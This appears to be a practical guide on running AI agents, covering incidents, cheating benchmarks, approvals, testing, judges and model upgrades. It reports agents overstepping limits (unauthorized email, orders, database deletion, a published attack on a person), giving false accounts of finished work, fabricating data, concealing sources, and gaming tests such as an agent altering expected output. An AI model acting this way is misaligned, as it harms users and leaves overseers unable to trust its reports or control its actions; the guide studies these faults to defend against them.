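OpenClaw ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The isolation did not protect Shambaugh, because publishing blog posts was part of the agent's job. That would have required a person to read each post before the agent published it, at least when the post named someone.

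It is still unclear how much the operator was involved. A later post on The Shamblog shows that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This suggests that a program was doing the work, but doesn't show what its instructions were. Another post there estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand. The agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which makes trolling less likely. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the published `SOUL.md` could be fake. If the operator did order the attack, an approval step wouldn't have helped, because the same person would have approved it.

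### Approvals with a gap

Instinct is a personal assistant that people use through their phone's messaging app. In August 2026, it sent an email from investor Katie Jacobs Stanton's account without asking her, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. The email was harmless, but Stanton disconnected the account. Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

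Another user, Annica Benning, returned a swimsuit and asked Instinct to show her alternatives from the same site. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but the order went through anyway, and she couldn't cancel it. In Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, her explanation is that Instinct asks for approval when it pays by credit card, but this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the developers tied approval to one payment method when they should have required it in the function that places orders, however the customer pays.

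Mint also describes a leak involving Grok Bot, a rival assistant. Shane Mac, a chief executive, used one agent for personal finances, with read-only access to his bank accounts, and another for work. The finance agent mixed up two chat groups with similar names and posted a screenshot of his balances in the company's Slack. Read-only access prevented the agent from moving money, but the agent could still reveal the balances because it was able to post in Slack.

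### Reporting work that wasn't done

An agent's closing message is generated text like the rest of its output. After a long series of edits, the agent is likely to write that the work is complete, and a plain agent loop doesn't check that claim against the files. Training is a plausible second cause if graders reward reports that sound complete, but the user reports below can't confirm it.

Orchid had a working service that listened for events, updated a database and wrote the new values to Redis, a fast data store. Orchid asked the agent to build the same thing in another service. The agent would leave out the Redis step or the database update and report that everything was done. When Orchid asked it to check its work, it repeated the claim, and all the tests passed. At other times, it called a task complete while tests were failing.

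Asking the agent whether it is sure therefore doesn't help much. In one kind of case, the agent removed a setting and then denied removing anything. Orchid had to tell it to check the Git history.

A study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience, covered in Common Dreams' *Caught Red-Handed*, collected nearly 700 similar incidents from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Some agents claimed to have fixed bugs that were still there, or produced metrics from data they had never analyzed. One agent, CofounderGPT, repeatedly said it had fixed a dashboard, then made up a dataset to support the claim.

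The study found nearly five times as many incidents at the end of the period as in October. But far more people were using agents by then, and users tend to post the most striking cases. The study is evidence that false reports happen with products from several companies, but its figures can't be used to estimate how often.

The researchers call these incidents "scheming". The evidence doesn't support that term for most false reports, since a model can write "done" without any plan to deceive. There is stronger evidence in other cases, such as one in which Google's Gemini used personal information without its user's consent and gave a false account of where the information came from. Its visible reasoning included a plan to conceal the source.

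An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence too. CofounderGPT told its user that it had been rushing "so you'd stop being angry". The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed when it should have verified. A model writes such replies afterwards, in response to an upset user, and they may just be what an apology usually sounds like. The trace is better evidence because it can show, for example, whether the PocketOS agent ever looked up which systems used the volume.

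### Passing the check without doing the work

Orchid also caught the agent cheating. Before changing a parser (a program that extracts data from text), Orchid wanted a test that failed because of the existing fault. The agent wrote a test with the new input, then changed a random field in the expected output so that the test would fail. It reported that the test had failed and that the code was ready to change. The test failed, as requested, but it was useless for checking the repair because it expected the wrong output.

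Cheating has a more specific explanation than overreach or false reports. Labs now improve models largely through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. According to Gray Swan, in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, this training rewards the model whenever it passes the check, so it can learn shortcuts that skip the task. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, makes the same argument in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* and adds that a model may also learn to evade monitors if that is an efficient way to get the reward. He first noticed the problem in tests on freelance jobs, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

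Government testers have found cheating that nobody prompted. CAISI, a US testing center at NIST, searched the logs of its own evaluations and found agents that had obtained the solutions or gamed the grader. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule, which includes some of what this section calls overreach. UK AISI uses a language model to detect cheating and treats the rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. These findings fit the training explanation but can't establish why the agents cheated.

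Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often models cheat across 25 scenarios. CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety published in October, reports the probability that a model cheats. The table combines figures from TechRadar, iAfrica and IT Brew. IT Brew doesn't specify the versions of some models.

| Test | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan tracker | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
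| Gray Swan tracker | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan tracker | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan tracker | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan tracker | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| CheatBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% |
| CheatBench | Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% |
| CheatBench | DeepSeek | 75% |
| CheatBench | Gemini | 75% |
| CheatBench | Grok | 78% |

Small differences in the tracker mean little. If its 25 scenarios have equal weight, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. A single scenario can't explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 62.8%, which requires cheating in at least 16 scenarios.

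The two tests also rank the best models differently. OpenAI's models take the first four places in the tracker, but none is in the top two on CheatBench. On both tests, Grok and at least some Gemini models cheat often.

### What this means for a cheaper model

Several models that a small team might choose to save money did badly on the tracker, including open-weight ones from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. The tracker doesn't compare prices, though, so it can't show that cheap models cheat more. Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads between agents also found large differences between models. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, points out that teams that self-host an open-weight model depend on the behavior its maker built in.

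The cost of cheating depends on how often a job offers a way to cheat and whether anyone notices when the agent does. At the earlier prices of 20 cents per job for a strong model and 2 cents for a cheap one, which aren't the actual prices of the models in the tracker, the cheap model saves $180 over 1,000 jobs. If one job in ten offers a way to cheat, a model with a 4.1% cheating rate would cheat about 4 times and one with a 62.8% rate about 63 times. The 59 extra cheats cancel out the saving if each costs more than about $3.

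If code catches every cheat and the strong model redoes those jobs, the extra cheats cost only about $12. A cheap model can therefore make sense for work that code can check reliably, such as comparing an invoice total with the attachment. It is a poor choice when the agent can edit the check or when the only evidence is the agent's own report.

Real jobs may offer fewer chances to cheat than scenarios designed to tempt a model. However, Gray Swan argues that agents encounter such chances many times a day, and recommends aiming for a cheating rate close to zero. Mazeika says that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating, so they are worth adding, but developers shouldn't rely on them.

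Orchid's experience shows why teams still choose cheap models. On a $20 subscription, a few requests to GPT-6.1 Sol used up Orchid's five-hour usage limit. Composer was fast and cheap, but using it wasted Orchid's time and caused stress. Orchid had seen many of the same faults in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and didn't know whether the newest models had them.

### Dry runs, undo and backups

A dry run calculates what an action would do without doing it. Before the invoice agent reorganizes its folders, the harness could list every file the agent plans to move or delete. At PocketOS, a dry run could have reported that the call would delete the production database and its backups. The report has to come from the service or from ordinary code, because a report written by the model will contain the same mistake as the model's plan. The files can also change before the real run, so the harness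 should check the list again just before acting. Some services don't offer dry runs.

Undo works best when the developer builds it into the tool. A delete function can move files to a trash folder for 30 days, and an email function can wait ten minutes before sending. The drawback is that the owner may want the disk space freed or the reply sent immediately. A message can't really be undone once other people have read it. MJ Rathbun's apology, for example, didn't remove the original post.

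The model shouldn't undo changes itself. When Orchid's agent put back the deleted function, it changed many files again, and any of those changes could have added a new error. Restoring a saved version with Git is safer, but Git can only restore what someone has saved in it. Orchid's agent sometimes found unsaved changes from other chats and deleted them. The harness can prevent this by saving the project before each run and giving each chat its own copy of the files.

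Backups help with damage that undo can't repair. They should be in a separate account, and its password should not be stored on the agent's machine. PocketOS had backups, but the call that deleted the database also deleted them. A backup also doesn't include anything that happened after it ran. If a rental company backs up at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the company loses 15 hours of reservations. Someone should occasionally restore a backup to check that it is complete.

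### Checking the outcome

The outcome check described earlier for the invoice agent would also catch a false report that it had filed 40 invoices. For Orchid's copied service, a test could send one event and then read both the database and Redis. The existing tests passed because they evidently didn't cover the missing parts.

A check against cheating also has to be one the agent can't change. In Orchid's case, the developer could write the expected output in a file and make it read-only. The harness would run the test on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the new code, where it should pass. The agent could still write code that returns the right answer only for that one input, so the harness also needs hidden tests of the kind Vaid recommends.

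Some results have no simple test. A program can confirm that a research report cites ten sources, but it can't easily tell whether the agent understood them. A person can read a random sample of the work instead. If 5% of jobs contain a fault and the owner checks 20 of them, the owner has a 64% chance of finding at least one faulty job.

### How carefully people approve

Human approval is the usual guard for actions the owner can't undo. It works only if the person reads the request and the request describes the action accurately. According to its later explanation, the PocketOS agent assumed it was deleting a volume used only for testing. If it had asked Crane for permission to "delete the unused test volume", he might well have agreed. The harness should build the request from facts it has looked up, such as the volume's name, its size and the programs that use it. It should then run exactly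 the call the person approved.

People who have to approve every small action may also start doing so reflexively, without reading the requests. Meta's executives gave this as a reason to limit approvals in Muse, the company's personal agent, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the owner has already authorized them. The owner can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

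This is a company's reasoning about its own product, not a measurement of how carefully people review requests. Fewer interruptions also make the product more pleasant to use. But the argument is plausible, and the matplotlib case supports it slightly. MJ Rathbun did report to its operator, who grew used to telling it not to ask.

Fewer requests are better only if they cover the right actions. As an invented example, suppose an owner who gets 60 requests a day catches half of the harmful ones, while another who gets three a day catches 90%. If the three requests cover 80% of the harmful actions, the second owner stops 72% of them. If they cover less than about 56%, the second owner stops fewer than the first. Benning's order shows how easily a rule can miss an action that belongs on the list.

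The invoice agent needs no approval to read email or look up suppliers, or to file an invoice that the owner can move back. It should need approval to delete files, change a supplier's bank details or send money. Once a day, the owner can look through that day's filed invoices in a list that the harness builds from the folders.

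## Testing, monitoring and model upgrades

When an owner reviews the invoices the agent filed that day, any mistakes they find can become tests. Each misfiled invoice is a real task with a known answer, so the developer can run it again after every change to the prompt, the tools or the model.

### A test set that two people can run

Two people can start with about 50 real jobs, picked at random from the past few months. For each job they save what the agent had at the start and write down what should be true at the end. If both of them do this separately for ten of the jobs, their disagreements will show which rules they never settled. A saved test might look like this:

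```
test: invoice-017
start: one email with an attachment, a copy of all folders
expect: one new file in "Hartley Plumbing", amount_cents 48000
forbid: changes to any other file, any email sent
runs: 5
```

The test checks the outcome rather than the method, because a test that required exactly four steps would fail an agent that found the supplier by a longer but correct route. The `forbid` line catches an agent that files the invoice and then deletes a folder. The tools have to work on copies, because 250 test runs with live tools could send 250 emails.

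When the agent fails in real use, the developers add that job to a list kept separate from the random sample. The random sample estimates how often the agent succeeds in normal work. The list of failures can't do that because its jobs are harder than average, but it shows whether an old fault has come back. The developers should also set some tasks aside and run them only before a release. If they adjust the prompt until all 50 tests pass, the score on those tests will overstate how well the agent works.

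### What 50 tasks can show

Suppose the agent succeeds on 45 of 50 independent tasks. The observed rate *p* is 90%, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Tasks | Observed success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
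| 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

A small improvement is hard to detect with an interval this wide. A team would need about 430 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90% to 95%.

Running both versions on the same tasks helps because the team can then look only at the tasks whose result changed. If the old version solved 45 of 50, the new one can fix at most five. Even a perfect score would be only weak evidence of an improvement, because if two equally good versions differed on five tasks, all five differences would favor the same version about 6% of the time. A serious decline is easier to detect, since the new version could fail any of the 45 tasks the old one solved.

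Running each of 50 tasks five times gives 250 results, but if results on the same task have a correlation of 0.6, they carry only about as much information as 74 independent tasks. Repeats are more useful for finding which tasks changed. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of small open models in which a single run per question missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions. Even five runs reveal only large changes. A fall from five successes to one is unlikely to be chance, but a fall to two could easily be. It makes sense to run every task five times and then repeat only those that seem to have changed, perhaps 20 times each.

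### Who decides whether a run succeeded

Code that inspects the final state is usually the best way to judge an agent's work, where someone can write it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic graders with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. Code written for the tasks matched the human verdict on 113, while a model judge matched it on 95. The model had access to only part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest, whereas the code read the application's state directly.

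An expert can judge whether a reply to an upset customer was tactful, but code can't. In the 2025 survey, 74% of the working agents relied on human evaluation. A team of two doesn't have time to read every run, so many developers have a second model grade the runs.

The usual way of checking such a judge is to count how often it agrees with people, which can be very misleading. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its jobs and the judge approves everything, the judge agrees with a human reviewer 90% of the time without catching a single failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

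κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here both are 0.9, so kappa is zero.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges that pick the better of two answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where the labels are expert preferences, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.49. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, its kappa was 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B nearly matched Opus on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.47, but reached only 0.28 on JudgeBench.

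Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between the 85% agreement and the kappa on MT-Bench. If guessing produced agreement half the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap is probably there because the 85% excludes ties, while the kappa apparently includes them.

A judge can also be consistent and wrong. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts, yet it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time. Answer length hardly influenced any of the 21 judges, although it was a major bias in 2023. Position tends to affect stronger models less, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 15% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Having more judges vote helped little in that study because the judges made the same mistakes.

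The most relevant test for a small team comes from a company that runs an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares the company's automatic quality gate with a full human review. In one batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. In one type of case, a customer with milk drinks in the cart mentions a dairy allergy, then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway.

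The model judge did detect these faults. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about orders confirmed wrongly or carts with the wrong contents. But the scoring sheet had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), so 113 of the 114 went under "brand voice". The developers had also connected the gate only to crashes and fixed checks, so the scores had no effect on it. The zero is therefore mostly the result of a fault in the company's own code. Expert review also made mistakes. In another batch, it raised 147 suspected problems, and a second round of checking confirmed 85 and rejected 22.

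Detailed scoring criteria probably make model judges much more reliable. *SecRespond* (2026), which grades agents that respond to computer break-ins, gave its judges such criteria. The judges' scores agreed closely with a security expert's (weighted kappa of 0.94), and no judge clearly favored its own model family.

Before relying on a judge, the team should grade about 60 runs by hand, including at least 20 failures, and count how many of those failures the judge catches. The judge should see the final state as well as the conversation. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recommends grading only what outside systems recorded, never the agent's account of its work. The team must also keep the judge's model the same while comparing two versions of the agent. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), moving a judge from Llama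 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of its correct verdicts into wrong ones.

### Traces and the first wrong step

When a test fails, the developer should be able to reconstruct the run from its trace. For each step, the trace should record the exact text sent to the model, the model's dated name and settings, the full reply, the tool calls, any retries, the time and the token counts. It should store each tool result both as it arrived and as the harness shortened it, because the failure may come from a line the harness cut. It should also record the versions of the prompt and tool descriptions. Traces include customers' private data, so the team should limit who can read them and delete them after a fixed period.

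Bilaniuc wrote the tracing code for Kept, his refund agent, before he wrote its loop. The trace then exposed bugs that no test covered, such as a failed model request whose record never closed. Each test of the loop now checks the outcome, the saved history and the trace, so the tests can catch a damaged history even when the reply is correct.

When a run fails, the step to look for is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. The fault came at step 16, when another agent left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison, and it led the system to answer five instead of six at step 19.

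To find the step that caused a failure, a developer can trace the wrong value in the final state back to where it first appears, then compare that step's input with its output. If the input was already wrong, the fault lies earlier, perhaps in a tool. Otherwise, the developer can correct the output by hand and rerun the agent from that point a few times. If the agent now succeeds, that step was probably the cause.

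The first visible mistake in a failed run often isn't the cause of the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 mistakes per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the mistakes other than the decisive one in each run. That is below the 80% repair rate assumed earlier for the 50-step task, but the sample contains only failed runs, and agents presumably repair more mistakes in runs that succeed.

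Programs can now do part of this search. The table shows the best results from Deng and colleagues (first two rows) and Qi and colleagues (the other rows). An answer counts as correct only if it gives the exact step.

| Failed runs | Where the errors came from | Right step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, mostly multi-agent research | The agents themselves | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | Researchers injected one per run | 80.3% |
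| τ²-Bench customer service, about 29 steps | The agents themselves | 52.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro coding, about 120 steps | The agents themselves | 24.4% |

The 80.3% is a poor guide to ordinary debugging. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by injecting an error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that such errors can stand out by their wording alone. In runs from two of the agent systems, a simple word-counting classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty one in 95 to 100% of cases. DeFA may not have used the same clues, since the ready-made models tested in that paper mostly didn't, but real mistakes may be much less conspicuous than injected ones.

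A small team can get most of the benefit from an ordinary prompt. On the customer-service runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the faulty step 52.5% of the time when asked for it directly, practically the same rate as the specialized method. On Who&When, GLM-5.2 named the exact step in only 18% of runs when it read the whole trace at once, but it came within three steps in 69%, which is close enough to show a person where to start reading.

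### Is it the agent's fault or the tool's?

Once the developers have found the step, they still have to decide what to repair. A failed tool call may mean that the model invented an argument or that the service was down. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, the October 2026 taxonomy by Li and colleagues, starts from this distinction.

Li and colleagues collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from public projects on GitHub. The GitHub failures came from 467 reports across 229 projects, which they selected from about 7,000 search hits by filtering and reading by hand. They sorted each failure by who was responsible, its type, the stage of the work and the ability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions. This produced 65 types in 16 families. A second annotator labeled 150 of the GitHub failures without seeing the first labels. Agreement between the two sets of labels had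 a kappa of 0.65 to 0.71, which means a fair number of cases were debatable.

On GitHub, 618 failures (52%) were mainly the agent's fault, 568 (47%) came from outside it, and ten were mixed. The types show how differently papers and projects describe the problem:

| Type of failure | GitHub | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| External API or tool failed | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Agent misused a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
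| Badly formatted input | 5.4% | 0% |
| Agent misread what it perceived | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Poor planning | 0.7% | 8.1% |

About 65% of the GitHub failures happened while the agent was carrying out actions mid-job, and 61% of those had causes outside the agent. A developer who rewords the prompt after every failed call will therefore often fix the wrong thing. Among 17 failures with a visible fix, ten had external causes, and all ten required a change outside the agent.

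These shares don't measure how often agents fail in each way, because people report a broken API more readily than a poor plan, which they may never notice. The GitHub evidence also ends in August 2025, and models have improved since then, so the counts may be out of date. The categories have held up better, since 68 of 69 failures from papers published later fitted an existing type.

### Why a better model can break a working agent

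Developers refine a prompt by testing it on one model and correcting what goes wrong, so the prompt ends up fitted to that model's behavior. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a prompt a behavioral specification, which a new model may interpret differently. For example, if the old model tended to skip the due date on invoices, the developer may have written "ALWAYS include the due date". A new model that follows instructions more strictly might then invent a date for an invoice that has none.

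Xu and Wu measured how much success rates on individual questions change between model versions, which an average score can hide. They ran 900 test questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted performance on a question as clearly better or worse only if the success rate rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

| Upgrade | Test | Average change, in points | Clearly better | Clearly worse |
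|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Expert knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The last row matters most for agents. The loss shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when the grader ignored small differences in formatting. The newer model followed the substance of the instructions about as well as the older one but made more small formatting errors, and a strict parser would reject the replies that contained them. The study used single questions, so it doesn't show how an agent that can retry would perform.

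*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports similar faults in a small manual test of Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals such as the new model's confidence, and none worked for every kind of task, so developers can't rely on them to predict which cases will break and still have to run tests.

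### Changing the model safely

To upgrade safely, developers should put a dated model name in a settings file long before the new model arrives. An undated name may start pointing to a new model without any change to the developer's code. The model, prompt, tool descriptions and harness should share one version number, because a prompt tuned for the new model may not suit the old one.

Then the developers run the full test set on both versions. Replaying recorded tool results from old traces costs little, but it works only while the new model makes the same calls as the old one. Complete runs require test copies of the real systems that the tools use. When a test fails, the developers should check whether the new model did the job badly or just differently. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan and colleagues also recommend retesting after any change to a prompt, tool, skill or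 workflow, since evidence about the old configuration may no longer apply.

If the tests pass, the new version gets a small share of real jobs. For an agent that handles 1,000 invoices a month, a 5% share is 50 invoices. Even if someone checks all 50, they have only a 64% chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% of jobs, so this stage catches common faults but misses many rarer ones. Each conversation should stay with one version.

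A team can roll back an upgrade by changing the setting to send new jobs to the old version. This stops working once the provider retires the old model, which is a good reason to upgrade weeks before that date.

After the change, the developers watch the cost and number of steps per job, the share of jobs that end as "unsure" or "blocked", and errors. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends canary tests, a few cases that reveal a change in the model's usual behavior. A team could run five of these every night. Even a dated model name may not guarantee identical behavior. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider may have silently changed the model. A single failure could also be due to randomness.

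### Retirements, outages and prices

Many developers replace a model only after it has been shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date, and only 55% of those late changes came within three months of it. In a hand-labeled sample of the late changes, 40% repaired a failure in a live system, while 45% mentioned no breakage.

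Longer notice seems to help developers make changes on time. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, 89% of the changes came late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. But leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, which may have made people plan ahead. The typical change was small, adding six lines to a program that only sends prompts and 63 to an agent.

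Silent failures are worse than crashes. About 8% of the real migrations in Kim's sample involved a silent failure. After its model was retired, a program for identifying dog breeds caught the resulting error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An error handler should stop the job and alert the owner.

OpenAI lists April 1, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, six months after it gave notice. GPT-4.1 seems to have had less warning. endoflife.date's *openai api models*, a third-party tracker, shows its status changing on October 14, 2026 and its shutdown on January 14, 2027. Kim notes that OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, and on October 30 a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum about the missing notice. Instead of relying on email for these dates, a team can run a short program every day that compares the model names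 in its settings with the provider's list.

During an outage, a background job such as filing invoices can wait in a queue. An agent that talks to customers needs to either tell them plainly that someone will reply later or switch to a second model from another provider. The backup model needs its own test results, because it will respond to the prompt differently. It should take over only between jobs, or after code has checked which actions already went through.

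When prices change, teams also need to track the cost per successful job. A model at half the price per token costs 25% more per job if it uses two and a half times as many tokens. A provider's recommended replacement for a retired model may also cost more, so the test run should record the cost along with the result.

### What the routine costs

These are rough estimates for the invoice agent, which makes four model calls and costs 20 cents per run. The judge reads 10,000 tokens per run at $5 per million, the price Norman and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026.

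| Work | Model calls | Price | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 50 tests, once | 0 | $0 | 17 |
| Run them five times each | 1,000 | $50 | 1 |
| Have a model judge those runs | 250 | $12.50 | 0 |
| Read 20 traces a week | 0 | $0 | 1 per week |
| Compare two models before an upgrade | 2,000 | $100 | 6 |

With a full test every month and two upgrades, the first year costs about $800, excluding the judge, and takes 93 hours of people's time. That time is by far the larger expense. For a coding agent that takes 50 steps and costs $2.90 per run, 250 runs would cost $725. A team testing such an agent might run 20 tasks three times each, for $174, and accept that it will notice only large changes.

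Much of what researchers do is unnecessary at this scale. The invoice agent doesn't need a model judge, because code can check the folders. It also doesn't need a specialized fault finder or 65 types of failure, because the labels "agent", "tool" and "both" are enough to decide what to repair. A software layer for switching between providers is optional too. In Kim's study, 70% of the projects that already had one still changed models late. A team with 30 jobs a month can skip the trial on a small share of traffic and instead read every result for a few weeks.

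Tests for forbidden actions are a bad place to save money. One refund to the wrong card in 250 runs is reason enough to hold back an upgrade, even if the average result improves. If 250 independent runs produce no wrong refunds, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, so the code that checks the card is still needed.
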